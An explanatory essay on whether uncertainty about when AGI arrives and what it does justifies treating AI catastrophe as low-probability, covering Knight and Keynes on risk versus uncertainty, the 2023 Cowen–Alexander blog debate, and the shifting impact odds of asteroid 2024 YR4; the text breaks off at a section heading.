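# Does uncertainty about AGI make it a low-probability risk?

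## Risk, uncertainty and what "low probability" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would do most economically valuable mental work at or above the human level. Nobody can say with confidence when such AI will arrive or exactly what it will be able to do, and informed people disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. In everyday conversation, people often conclude that because nobody knows, it is reasonable to carry on as if the chance were small. Others hold that a danger deserves extra weight because nobody can measure it.

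Both arguments start from ignorance and end with advice. Whether either is sound depends on where probabilities come from and what a person may reasonably do without them. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1920s, mostly with business ventures and wars in mind.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls an AGI catastrophe a "low-probability risk" may mean that the evidence supports a small number, such as one in ten thousand, reached by counting or calculation. They may instead mean that the evidence supports no number, and say "low" by default because nobody has demonstrated the risk. Or they may be recommending that governments leave the risk out of policy.

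How likely an event is, how much harm it would do, and how well we know its likelihood are separate questions. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year. That probability is small and well supported, but the owner still insures the house because the expected loss is $300 a year and losing it would ruin her. A city may know that a certain pavement floods every autumn and do nothing about it, because the puddle harms nobody. A port authority that has no idea how often a new kind of fuel tanker explodes can't conclude that explosions are rare, because even "small" is a vague estimate of the probability, and the authority doesn't have an estimate yet.

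Some of the confusion comes from the word "risk". Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) point out in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that many definitions of risk require a probability. In 1983, Britain's Royal Society defined risk as the probability of an adverse event in a stated period, and the European Union's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Anyone who uses the word in either sense assumes that a meaningful probability exists.

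### What Knight and Keynes separated

The standard distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), in which the American economist Frank Knight tried to explain why businesses make profits. Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. In champagne production, for example, some bottles burst in every cellar, but the share that bursts hardly changes, so the producer counts the breakage as a cost, like labour. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his works can also calculate an estimate, but there are too few decisions like his to show how often such estimates are wrong.

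John Maynard Keynes also published a book on probability in 1921, but his best-known statement on the subject is in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). There he described a scale of uncertainty, with roulette at one end and life expectancy and the weather a little way along it. At the far end he put the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. Of these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, explains that Keynes saw uncertainty as a matter of degree and measurable risk as the special case.

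In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) uses an urn of 250 balls to distinguish risk, bounded uncertainty, pure Knightian uncertainty and ignorance. A player who draws a blue ball wins $1,000, and a player who draws a green ball loses $1,000. If the player knows that 50 balls are green, she faces a risk of 20%. If she knows only that between 25 and 50 are green, her chance of losing is between 10% and 20%, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. If she knows nothing about the mix, she is in (or very near) pure Knightian uncertainty, where she can name the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A range from 1.99% to 2% is risk for all practical purposes, and a range from 1% to 99% is hardly better than no range at all. If she does not even know what the colours stand for, she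 is in what Sunstein calls ignorance.

Planners use a broader term, deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* and the DMDU Society, an association of specialists in such decisions, define it in nearly the same way, as a situation in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how much the various outcomes matter. For example, a town may be deciding how high to build a sea wall when its engineers use competing models of sea-level rise and attach different odds to each, and its residents cannot agree whether the beach is worth more than the houses behind it. Better tide gauges would help with the models but would not settle the disagreement about the beach.

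Zanotti and colleagues put general-purpose AI systems well towards the unmeasurable end of the scale. They argue that before a wide release, a developer can foresee that somebody will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but it is unclear how anyone would assign a probability to that. The list of possible harms is also incomplete, because people find uses for these systems that their makers never planned. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI produces horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. But he also thinks that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can often defend at least a range. So people may know something about the probability even if nobody can give an exact figure.

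Keynes, as Sunstein reports, criticized the habits people fall back on when they don't know the probabilities. One of these habits looks much like dismissing AGI risk because it is uncertain. People treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, and largely ignore changes whose character they cannot foresee. Sunstein's modern example is the argument that AI will not produce horrific harm because new technologies have not done so thus far. This could be a real argument if AI resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that matter, but people who make it by reflex are only assuming that it does.

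### Where a probability can come from

People can justify a probability with past frequencies, a trusted theory or personal judgement. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* classifies probabilities in much the same way, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later applied such a division to forecasts of extinction from AI.

An insurer cannot tell whether a particular building will burn, but she can estimate the risk by counting past fires among similar buildings. For this she needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one, and a base rate, the frequency of the event in that set. The cases must be similar in ways that affect the outcome. Knight repeats a textbook example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. This does not show that the Philippines were healthier, because a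 general population includes infants and the very old and an army does not. Knight also observes that people can always form a class if they accept a loose enough resemblance. AGI has never arrived before, so any class for it will be loose, and someone who files it under "new machines" will get a very different base rate from someone who files it under "species that displaced their rivals".

A probability can be calculated from a trusted theory without counting past cases. The chance of rolling a six with a perfect die is one in six, and Knight thought it ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. This method works only if the theory is correct and fits the case, so the same calculation gives the wrong answer for a loaded die. No accepted theory of AGI lets anyone calculate when it will arrive or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, in the way that astronomers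 calculate an orbit.

That leaves personal judgement, which yields a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes something, whether or not data or theory support it. Other people can still have reason to trust such a number. Knight noticed that where similar events are lacking, one can group the same person's judgements instead and see how often she turns out to be right. If about seven in ten of the events a forecaster rates at 70% happen, others have a reason to use her numbers. But Knight added that this reputation applies to a more or less defined field of prediction. A good record of forecasting elections a year ahead is weak support for a claim about a technology that does not exist yet.

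Under the Principle of Insufficient Reason, people who know nothing about the probabilities treat each possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the question is whether AGI will arrive by 2060, yes or no, the principle gives 50%. If the possibilities are instead that AGI arrives before 2040, between 2040 and 2060, or after 2060 if ever, each gets a third, and the chance of AGI by 2060 becomes 67% without any new information. Saying "We have no idea, so call it close to zero" is similarly arbitrary and has even less justification, because it doesn't follow a rule as the equal split does.

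### Arrival and harm

The question about AGI is really two questions. For catastrophes that AGI causes,

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(AGI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given AGI).

The first term on the right is the arrival factor, and the second is the harm factor. The harm factor covers only the cases in which AGI has arrived, so the formula holds even if the two factors are not independent.

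Suppose someone thinks the arrival factor for 2050 could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If the harm factor is 1%, the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 0.9%. If the harm factor is 20%, it is between 2% and 18%. Her uncertainty about arrival is the same in both cases, and it doesn't help her choose between 1% and 20%. Anyone arguing that the chance of catastrophe is small has to argue that one of the factors is small, and being unsure when AGI will arrive is not evidence that it won't.

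The chance that AGI causes a catastrophe by a given date cannot exceed the chance that it arrives by that date. If AGI has only a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2030 is at most 5%, however likely it would be to cause one after arriving. But the chance that AGI arrives by 2060 is at least as high as the chance that it arrives by 2030, and may be far higher, so a low chance of arrival this decade does not imply a low chance in the longer term.

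One complication is that timing may affect harm. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 40% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2060. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe by 2060 is 10% after an early arrival and 5% after a late one, because people would have had more time to prepare. The total chance of catastrophe is then 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 5%. Dividing by the 70% chance that AGI arrives by 2060 gives a harm factor of about 7%. New evidence about timing would change that figure, but the 10% and 5% are separate assumptions that can't be derived from uncertainty about dates.

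### The view that a chooser always has a number

Many economists reject Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman, in a passage that both Sunstein and Kay quote, wrote that he did not believe it valid: "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." He was following the statistician L. J. Savage, for whom probability is personal. On this view, we can infer something about people's probabilities from their choices. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss from a possible accident. A minister who cares only about the average cost and turns the measure down has acted as if the accident had a chance below one in a thousand, even if she has no number in mind.

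An older argument, which Kay traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is meant to show that the implied probabilities should be consistent. Suppose a man will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by 2040, and $55 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells him both, he pays $115 and collects $100 whatever happens. This is a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Kay replies that rational people decline most bets and say "I don't know". That works for a horse race but is less help to a government, because permitting, restricting and waiting are all choices with consequences. Keynes himself granted that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had done the calculation.

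The better reply, which Sunstein also cites, comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. A questioner could certainly get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but probably nobody would act on it. It isn't rational to rely on a number just because someone can always be made to give one. Sunstein makes the same point with his two Labradors. An observer could infer subjective probabilities from their decisions about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still have no idea of the odds.

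Elster's and Friedman's points are partly compatible. A person who must choose will act in a way that fits some probability, but that fit is no evidence that the probability is right. The remaining dispute is whether she should use such a probability to decide, or use a rule that doesn't need one, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, conceded that the distinction makes no difference to conduct in a single isolated case. Measurability matters to business because a firm or an insurer can pool many measurable risks into a steady cost. An isolated case can't be pooled, so the person forms an estimate and treats it like any other chance. He thought people rarely face a case so isolated, except when a decision stakes a whole fortune or a life. An AGI catastrophe on the scale of extinction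 would be a case of that kind.

Suppose a follower of Savage takes the arrival of AGI as given and finds two values for the harm factor, 1% and 30%, equally credible. Her probability of harm is then their average, 15.5%. To lower it to 1%, she would need a reason to rule out 30%, and not knowing which value is right doesn't give her one.

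## The argument from uncertainty to safety: Cowen and Alexander, 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, two widely read bloggers disagreed about what follows from not knowing how AI will turn out. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thought that because nobody can predict AI's effects, people should worry less about extinction and keep building. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought this was plainly a mistake and called it the "safe uncertainty fallacy".

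### Cowen's post

Cowen made his case in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in an unusual period, physically safe under their country's dominance and without any truly radical change in technology. He expected AI to bring such a change and to panic many people who had never lived through one.

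Cowen then argued that nobody who saw the beginnings of printing, fossil fuels or fire had any real idea of what they would bring. The printing press enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also gave the world the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, and that nobody is good at predicting the longer-term ones.

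Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" in response to predictions of high existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Under this approach, "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considers extinction by AI a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine, so he thinks the fact that it is possible should not impress people very much.

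He also concluded that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He imagined a reader asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered that nobody can stay on the ground, because the quiet period is ending with or without AI, so people should at least get some benefit from the change. AI would make intelligence more freely available, could help against other existential risks and might prolong American leadership. Waiting might lead to a Chinese version of the same problem, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He still favoured work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme.

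A person can hold one of these conclusions without the other. Someone could think extinction quite likely and still agree that nobody can stop AI, or think it very unlikely and want to slow down for other reasons. Alexander challenged the first conclusion.

### Alexander's reply

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander reduced Cowen's argument to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain and we can't predict anything about it, it'll be fine. He wrote that people had long reasoned this way about when advanced AI would arrive, and that AI had then progressed faster than most of them expected. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, so he too thought humanity would probably survive. He objected to inferring safety from uncertainty, and said he would still object even if AI never did anything wrong.

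The words "it'll be fine" are Alexander's, and Cowen had predicted a large amount of disruption. But Cowen also wrote that the good would considerably outweigh the bad, and he treated unpredictability as a reason to stop engaging with the case for extinction on its own terms. His reasoning is close enough to an argument from uncertainty to safety that Alexander's charge is worth testing. Alexander said he had trouble working out the strong version of the argument, and offered three guesses.

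### Rival base rates

Alexander's first guess is that Cowen was relying on a base rate. By that reasoning, hardly anything kills humanity, so it takes a strong argument to justify more than a very low probability, and nobody has one when everything is so uncertain. Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. No such ship has ever come, so there is no base rate, and it would be odd to conclude that the ship is harmless.

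Alexander shows how easily two rough base rates for the risk that AI kills humanity can conflict. One person counts a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and gets about 0%. Another counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded its parent species, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. Alexander says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives about 100%. Members of the forum LessWrong call this "reference class tennis".

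Neither count is good evidence about the risk from AGI. If every major invention carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, a hundred in a row would still be harmless about 37% of the time (0.99^100), so we can't tell from the record whether the risk is zero or 1%. The species count is also a poor comparison because no earlier species designed its successor or tried to choose what the successor would want, and when one population slowly evolves into another, the new one hasn't wiped out the old one.

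*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a different reference class: technologies that destroyed what people at the time thought of as the world. Farming would have felt like an existential risk to a hunter-gatherer band. The frequency in this class is high, but it measures how often a way of life ended, and the descendants of hunter-gatherers are still alive.

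Base rates are useful in some of these arguments. Alexander himself doubts that a drug cures cancer if nobody has evidence that it does, because most things don't cure cancer. People agree on the reference class in that case, and researchers have tested many of its members. But people disagree about which class AGI belongs to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Cowen passage by passage, agreed with him about almost every past technology but thought AI was different in kind. He argued that earlier inventions were tools for human purposes, whereas AI would be an intelligence stronger and faster than ours. Whether or not he is right, anyone who uses the low base rate has to defend a view of what AGI will be like, which radical agnosticism was meant to make unnecessary.

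### One bad outcome among many

Alexander's second guess is that Cowen was counting possibilities and treating them as equally likely. If AI could lead to a hundred different futures and extinction is one of them, this method gives extinction a 1% chance. The aliens in the starship might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or kill everyone, or they might have died long ago. If an author lists a hundred such possibilities, the chance that the aliens kill everyone is 1%, and if the author thinks of more than two hundred, it falls below half a percent.

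This is the equal split of the Principle of Insufficient Reason. If a list contains *n* outcomes and *k* of them are fatal, the principle gives

P(extinction) = *k*/*n*.

If every scenario on a list is equally likely, the probability of extinction depends on how the list is divided. With two entries, "everyone dies" and "everyone doesn't", it is 1/2. If survival is divided into 99 varieties and death remains a single entry, it falls to 1/100. If death is instead divided into 99 varieties, with a separate entry for each kind of plague and each kind of war, it rises to 99/100. These changes don't reflect any new information about AI. Alexander asks whether aliens whose religion makes them hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years are "one scenario" in the same sense as aliens who want to study us. Since there is no rule for how finely to divide the scenarios, treating them as equally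 likely doesn't give a definite probability.

Cowen is right that any detailed scenario about AI is unlikely, but many unlikely scenarios can add up to a large risk. If a hundred scenarios have a 1% chance each and forty of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 40%. To get a low figure, Cowen would have to show that the fatal scenarios are few or that their combined probability is small. Mowshowitz thinks they make up most of the probability, because he expects a greater intelligence to take control of the future by one route or another and considers the details largely irrelevant. That claim may be false, but the improbability of each route doesn't refute it.

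The same trick can make any date look unlikely. In *The basic argument for AI safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell says that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, within five years. A commenter replied that there are so many possible decades that each one has a very small chance. But large companies are trying to build superintelligence now, and the commenter needs a reason to treat this decade like one picked at random from the next ten thousand years.

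### Whether ignorance means 50%

After rejecting a list of a hundred possibilities, Alexander ends by considering only two, that a statement is true or that it is false. He writes that if you have total uncertainty about a statement, such as the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?", you should assign it a probability of 50%.

That number also depends on the list. If every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, plimmish or dorn, a reader who knows equally little about all three can't give each a 50% chance, because the probabilities would add up to 150%.

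Alexander's rule is easier to defend when the words mean nothing, since the reader then has no more reason to believe the statement than its denial. But for "AI will cause human extinction", we know what extinction is, that people live on every continent, and something about how developers build these systems. Any of this can give us a reason to think the statement more or less likely than its denial. Alexander himself uses 33% for AI rather than 50%, and he says that figure comes from having thought about the question a lot.

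He is more convincing when he says that anyone with a different estimate can't rely on uncertainty alone and needs to make a specific case. That applies to 1% and 33%, and also to 50%, though he doesn't say so, because ignorance doesn't support any particular number.

People who profess ignorance often have a number in mind anyway. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who writes that predictions of AI catastrophe vary widely "because we are clueless", and so we can't learn much about the world from them. She also writes that the forecasters with the lower figures are probably closer to the truth. She may be right, but cluelessness can't be her reason, because it would count against the low figures as much as the high ones.

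### No proof, so zero

On the third reading, an unproven claim gets a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the early assurances that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

A failure to find something is better evidence that it isn't there when the search was more likely to find it. Suppose a compound has a 20% chance of being toxic, and a laboratory test catches nine in ten toxic compounds and never gives a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance of toxicity to about 2%. If the test caught only one in ten toxic compounds, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 18%. For AGI the search is weak, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can test its predecessors, but how far those results apply to AGI is part of the dispute.

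A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called the choice of default "null hypothesis football". One side assumes there is no risk until someone proves there is, the other assumes there is a risk until someone proves safety, and each thinks the burden of proof is on the other. A burden of proof can be a sensible rule for making decisions, but it doesn't measure likelihood. A jury that thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should acquit him, but the jurors shouldn't then conclude that the chance he is guilty is zero.

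It isn't clear that Cowen holds this view, since he called extinction distant and never called it impossible. Alexander complains that "distant" could mean 33%, the 5–10% he attributes to the median AI researcher, or 1%. A newer survey, which the commentator Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, also leaves a wide range. When researchers were asked in December 2024 about the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment, a quarter gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. "Distant" might describe 1% but seems wrong for 25%, and people would want very different policies depending on which Cowen meant.

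### A better case for Cowen

None of Alexander's guesses does justice to three points in or near Cowen's post, each of which supports something.

One concerns stories with many steps. Cowen made fun of a nine-part argument built on eight new conceptual categories, and there is a serious point behind the joke. If a catastrophe requires every step in a chain, its probability by that route is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

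where each *p* is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Nine steps at 90% each give 39%. At 80% they give 13%, and at 50% they give 0.2%. A person who finds every step plausible can easily believe the conclusion far too strongly. The product also can't be larger than its smallest factor, so a critic who shows that one necessary step has a 2% chance has capped the whole route at 2%.

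But the critic has to show this, and counting the steps isn't enough, because the same number of steps can give a probability of 39% or 0.2%, depending on how likely each step is. The steps may also depend on each other, so that once the first two happen the rest are nearly certain. And if there are several routes to the same catastrophe, the chance that at least one leads to it is higher than the chance for any single route. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that questions are unknowable when they look more than a decade ahead and need several assumptions to hold. If so, we can't justify either a high estimate or a low one.

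Worriers tend to answer that their argument is short. Mowshowitz says his expectation of disaster doesn't rest on a complex chain of reasoning. More recently, Alexander argued in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last and that they will at some point exceed human intelligence. He said he needed nothing more complicated than that. But this argument is about what AI will be able to do. To conclude that AI will cause extinction, one also has to assume that such systems would have goals that conflict with ours and that people would fail to notice or stop them, and a short argument can hide these steps.

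Cowen next argues that people get gloomier the longer they talk about an open future, because it is easier to destroy than to create. A writer can describe the end of the world in a sentence, but nobody can describe how millions of firms, officials and households would adapt, because no one person knows what they will all do. Cowen appeals here to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how widely knowledge is scattered through a society. This is a good reason to distrust confidence that has grown only from going over the same scenarios. If a person's estimate of the risk rose from 5% to 40% over a year of reading such scenarios and she can't name anything she learned, she should probably bring it back down. But Cowen's point gives her no reason to go below 5%, and it doesn't answer arguments about how a particular kind of system would behave. Mowshowitz said he almost never hears anyone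 reason from the ease of destruction.

If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can foresee what a pause would do either. A pause might give researchers more time for alignment work, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead, and precaution can do harm that nobody has accounted for. So uncertainty alone is no argument for either slowing down or speeding up. Cowen's conclusion that we should "take the plunge" relied on predictions that the benefits would be immense, that a Chinese lead would be worse and that cooperation would fail. Those may be good predictions, but Cowen also thinks nobody can foresee the medium term, so he has to explain why he can make them. Mowshowitz used the plane analogy against him, arguing that if everyone must eventually board a plane that may not land, the sensible thing is to work on aircraft safety first.

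### What Cowen said later

Cowen returned to the subject later in the spring of 2023 on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's economics podcast. According to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he puts the burden of proof on the worriers, who need to make a more convincing case. He also thinks they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". The second complaint doesn't require a low probability. A 30% risk is far from certain, and someone who accepted that figure could still think the proposed remedy would restrict liberty too much.

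By the summer of 2026 Cowen was putting more emphasis on inevitability. Asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered in The Free Press, "Not much." If he is right, that matters a great deal for policy, but it isn't evidence about the size of the danger, since people can't stop an earthquake either, whether it is mild or severe.

Cowen had also begun to test whether the worriers were sincere. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he told them to buy put options, which pay out if prices fall below a set level. The journalist Tom Chivers had said that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a real chance that it would kill everyone, so betting on a fall would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when the options would pay off before everyone died.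 He said someone could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them as insurance. Since few worriers do, he suspects that deep down they don't expect AI to be that bad.

The test works on people who expect a visible crisis first. But someone who gives a 90% chance to a boom and 10% to a sudden catastrophe has no use for the options, so not buying them isn't inconsistent. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) answered in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment advice he had received from AI safety advocates was mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia", and had paid off well. Even if Cowen did catch the worriers in bad faith, he would learn very little about AI.

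### From "we cannot rule it out" to "it is likely"

People can just as easily make the opposite mistake, starting from the same ignorance and treating a catastrophe as probable because nobody can rule it out.

Mowshowitz comes close to arguing from uncertainty to doom in his reply to Cowen. He says that if we are going to be radically agnostic, we should consider most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds and their values, and most of those contain nothing we would care about. Counting arrangements of matter makes doom nearly certain, just as counting kinds of friendly alien in the starship example makes it negligible. But developers don't pick arrangements of matter at random, and they don't pick futures at random from Cowen's list either. Mowshowitz also argues separately that a system with almost any ambitious goal would do better at it by taking control. That claim is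 about how such systems behave, and people can examine it without counting possibilities.

Chappell's floor of 1% is more modest but has some of the same problems. He is right that giving superintelligence within five years a probability below 1% takes a lot of confidence, and that anyone who does so should have grounds. But uncertainty alone can't justify a 1% floor for every possibility, gingerbread aliens included, because the probabilities of 101 mutually exclusive possibilities would then add up to more than 100%. Superintelligence deserves a higher probability than the aliens because there is evidence that people know how to make AI more capable and are doing so.

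Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, noticed a subtler version. People who study existential risks tend to be more concerned about the risks that are harder to analyse. He thinks people may reasonably give a possible threat to human survival a probability of something like 10% when they first hear of it. Suppose they do this for ten threats, and later research settles nine of them. On average, about eight of the nine will turn out to be harmless, and their probabilities will drop to nearly zero. The tenth, which nobody could study, stays at 10% and ends up close to the top of the list. That may still be a fair estimate, but the threat ranks so high because research on it made no progress, and a newcomer would be wrong to take its rank as a sign that experts have found something alarming.

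The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, avoids both mistakes. He joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and with stakes this high he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, a figure he offers as a supposition, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. His case for studying the problem requires that extinction be possible and that the research have some chance of helping, but he doesn't need to decide whether extinction is likely.

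## Asteroid 2024 YR4: a probability computed from physics

Unlike Cowen and Alexander, who had no calculation behind their views of the danger from AI, astronomers calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth. In February 2025 they estimated about a 3% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit on 22 December 2032, the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object that size or larger. Within a week they had lowered the estimate almost to zero.

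### From points of light to a percentage

The ATLAS telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. The asteroid circles the Sun once every four years, so it comes near Earth again in 2028 and 2032. Borzych (2025) recounts in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, his review for NASA, that three centres that monitor asteroids soon calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth in 2032. One centre is at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one belongs to the European Space Agency (ESA), and the third, NEODyS, is in Italy.

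A telescope image gives the asteroid's position against the background stars, with a small error. Many slightly different orbits fit a handful of such positions. An analyst finds the orbit that fits best, works out how far the true orbit could plausibly differ from it, and draws a large random sample from that range, in which the better-fitting orbits turn up more often. A computer then follows every orbit in the sample forward under the pull of the Sun and planets. The estimate is

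P(impact) ≈ (sampled orbits that hit) / (all sampled orbits).

*The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) used this method for a possible collision with the Moon. In its simulation, 410 copies of the asteroid struck the Moon, and it reported a probability of 4.1%, which implies a sample of about 10,000 copies. NASA's system uses a faster method than plain sampling, but its percentages mean the same thing.

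The asteroid was either on course to hit Earth or it wasn't, and the percentage described what astronomers knew. In that sense it was as much a statement of belief as Alexander's 33%. Unlike Alexander, though, the analysts had little freedom to choose another number, because they calculated theirs from observations and the law of gravity.

At the peak, NASA put the probability of impact at 3.1%, ESA at 2.8% and NEODyS at 2.3%, partly because the centres evaluate the observations differently. Analysts gave less weight to observatories that reported no margin of error, and left out some that relied on outdated star catalogues. Sunstein would call the result bounded uncertainty, with a range of less than one percentage point.

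### Why the number rose and then collapsed

Astronomers knew the plane of the asteroid's orbit well, but not how far along the orbit it would be on the day in 2032, so its possible positions formed a long, thin line.

Suppose the line is 1,000,000 km long, every point on it is equally likely, and Earth covers 13,000 km of it. The chance of impact is then 1.3%. New observations shorten the line to 400,000 km, and Earth is still on it, so the chance rises to about 3.3%. Further observations shorten it to 200,000 km, and now it ends before it reaches Earth. The chance is zero. (In reality the points near the ends of the line are less likely than those in the middle, so the probability dwindles instead of stopping dead.)

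NASA's estimates, from Borzych's review and from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), followed this pattern:

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

A bright Moon stopped all observations between 9 and 15 February, and by the time the sky was dark again the asteroid had become too faint for small telescopes. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in probability to observations from the second half of the month, most of them made with some of the largest telescopes on the ground.

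Uncertainty did make the early probability of impact low. In December, when astronomers knew least about the orbit, their figure was 0.05%, because Earth took up only a small part of the very long line of positions where the asteroid might be. But they could measure the length of that line and how likely each part of it was, and nobody has measured anything comparable for Cowen's list of possible futures. Even for the asteroid, the low early figure would have been a bad reason to stop looking, since it rose about sixtyfold in eight weeks.

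The experts also expected the probability to fall. When it was 1.3%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observatories and analysts that the United Nations recommended, told governments in its *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) that by April it might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop back below 1%. One might ask why they didn't report it as zero, since they expected it to fall.

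The reason is that today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later, each weighted by its chance. Suppose the figure in April could only be 20% or zero, and call the chance of the higher figure *q*. Then

1.3% = *q* × 20% + (1 − *q*) × 0,

which makes *q* 6.5%. There is a 93.5% chance that the whole scare comes to nothing, and 1.3% is still the right number in January. So a person who says that a danger will probably turn out to be nothing may well be right, but she hasn't given a reason to treat it as nothing now.

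### The Moon stays on the line

As the range of the asteroid's possible positions shrank away from Earth, it still included the Moon. NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 1.7% in late February 2025, when it concluded that the asteroid no longer posed a significant risk to Earth, and at 4.3% by that June. By then the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground to see, and astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn whether it would hit the Moon.

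They got one earlier. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to photograph it on 18 and 26 February 2026. Their paper has enough figures for anyone to repeat the calculation roughly. Along one axis through Earth, the old prediction placed the asteroid at 269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon it had to be between 257,870 and 260,500 km. If the errors follow a bell curve, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its centre, then

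P = Φ((260,500 − 269,000)/23,000) − Φ((257,870 − 269,000)/23,000) ≈ Φ(−0.37) − Φ(−0.48) ≈ 4.2%,

which is very close to NASA's published 4.3%. The new observations moved the prediction to 280,610 km and cut the standard deviation to 720 km. The nearest position that would hit the Moon is now about 28 standard deviations away, so the chance is zero for any practical purpose.

The new prediction differs from the old one by only half of the old one's standard deviation, so the astronomers were not correcting a mistake. NASA (2026) says its update reflects better precision, not a change in the asteroid's path. NASA now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km above the lunar surface. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, September 2026) puts the asteroid's diameter at about 61 metres and reports that the Webb observations exclude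 any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

Nobody can tell from this one miss whether 4.3% was a good estimate, because if it was, about 96 in 100 such asteroids would still miss. The same method has worked for many other orbits, which supports the estimate.

### How often asteroids of each size hit

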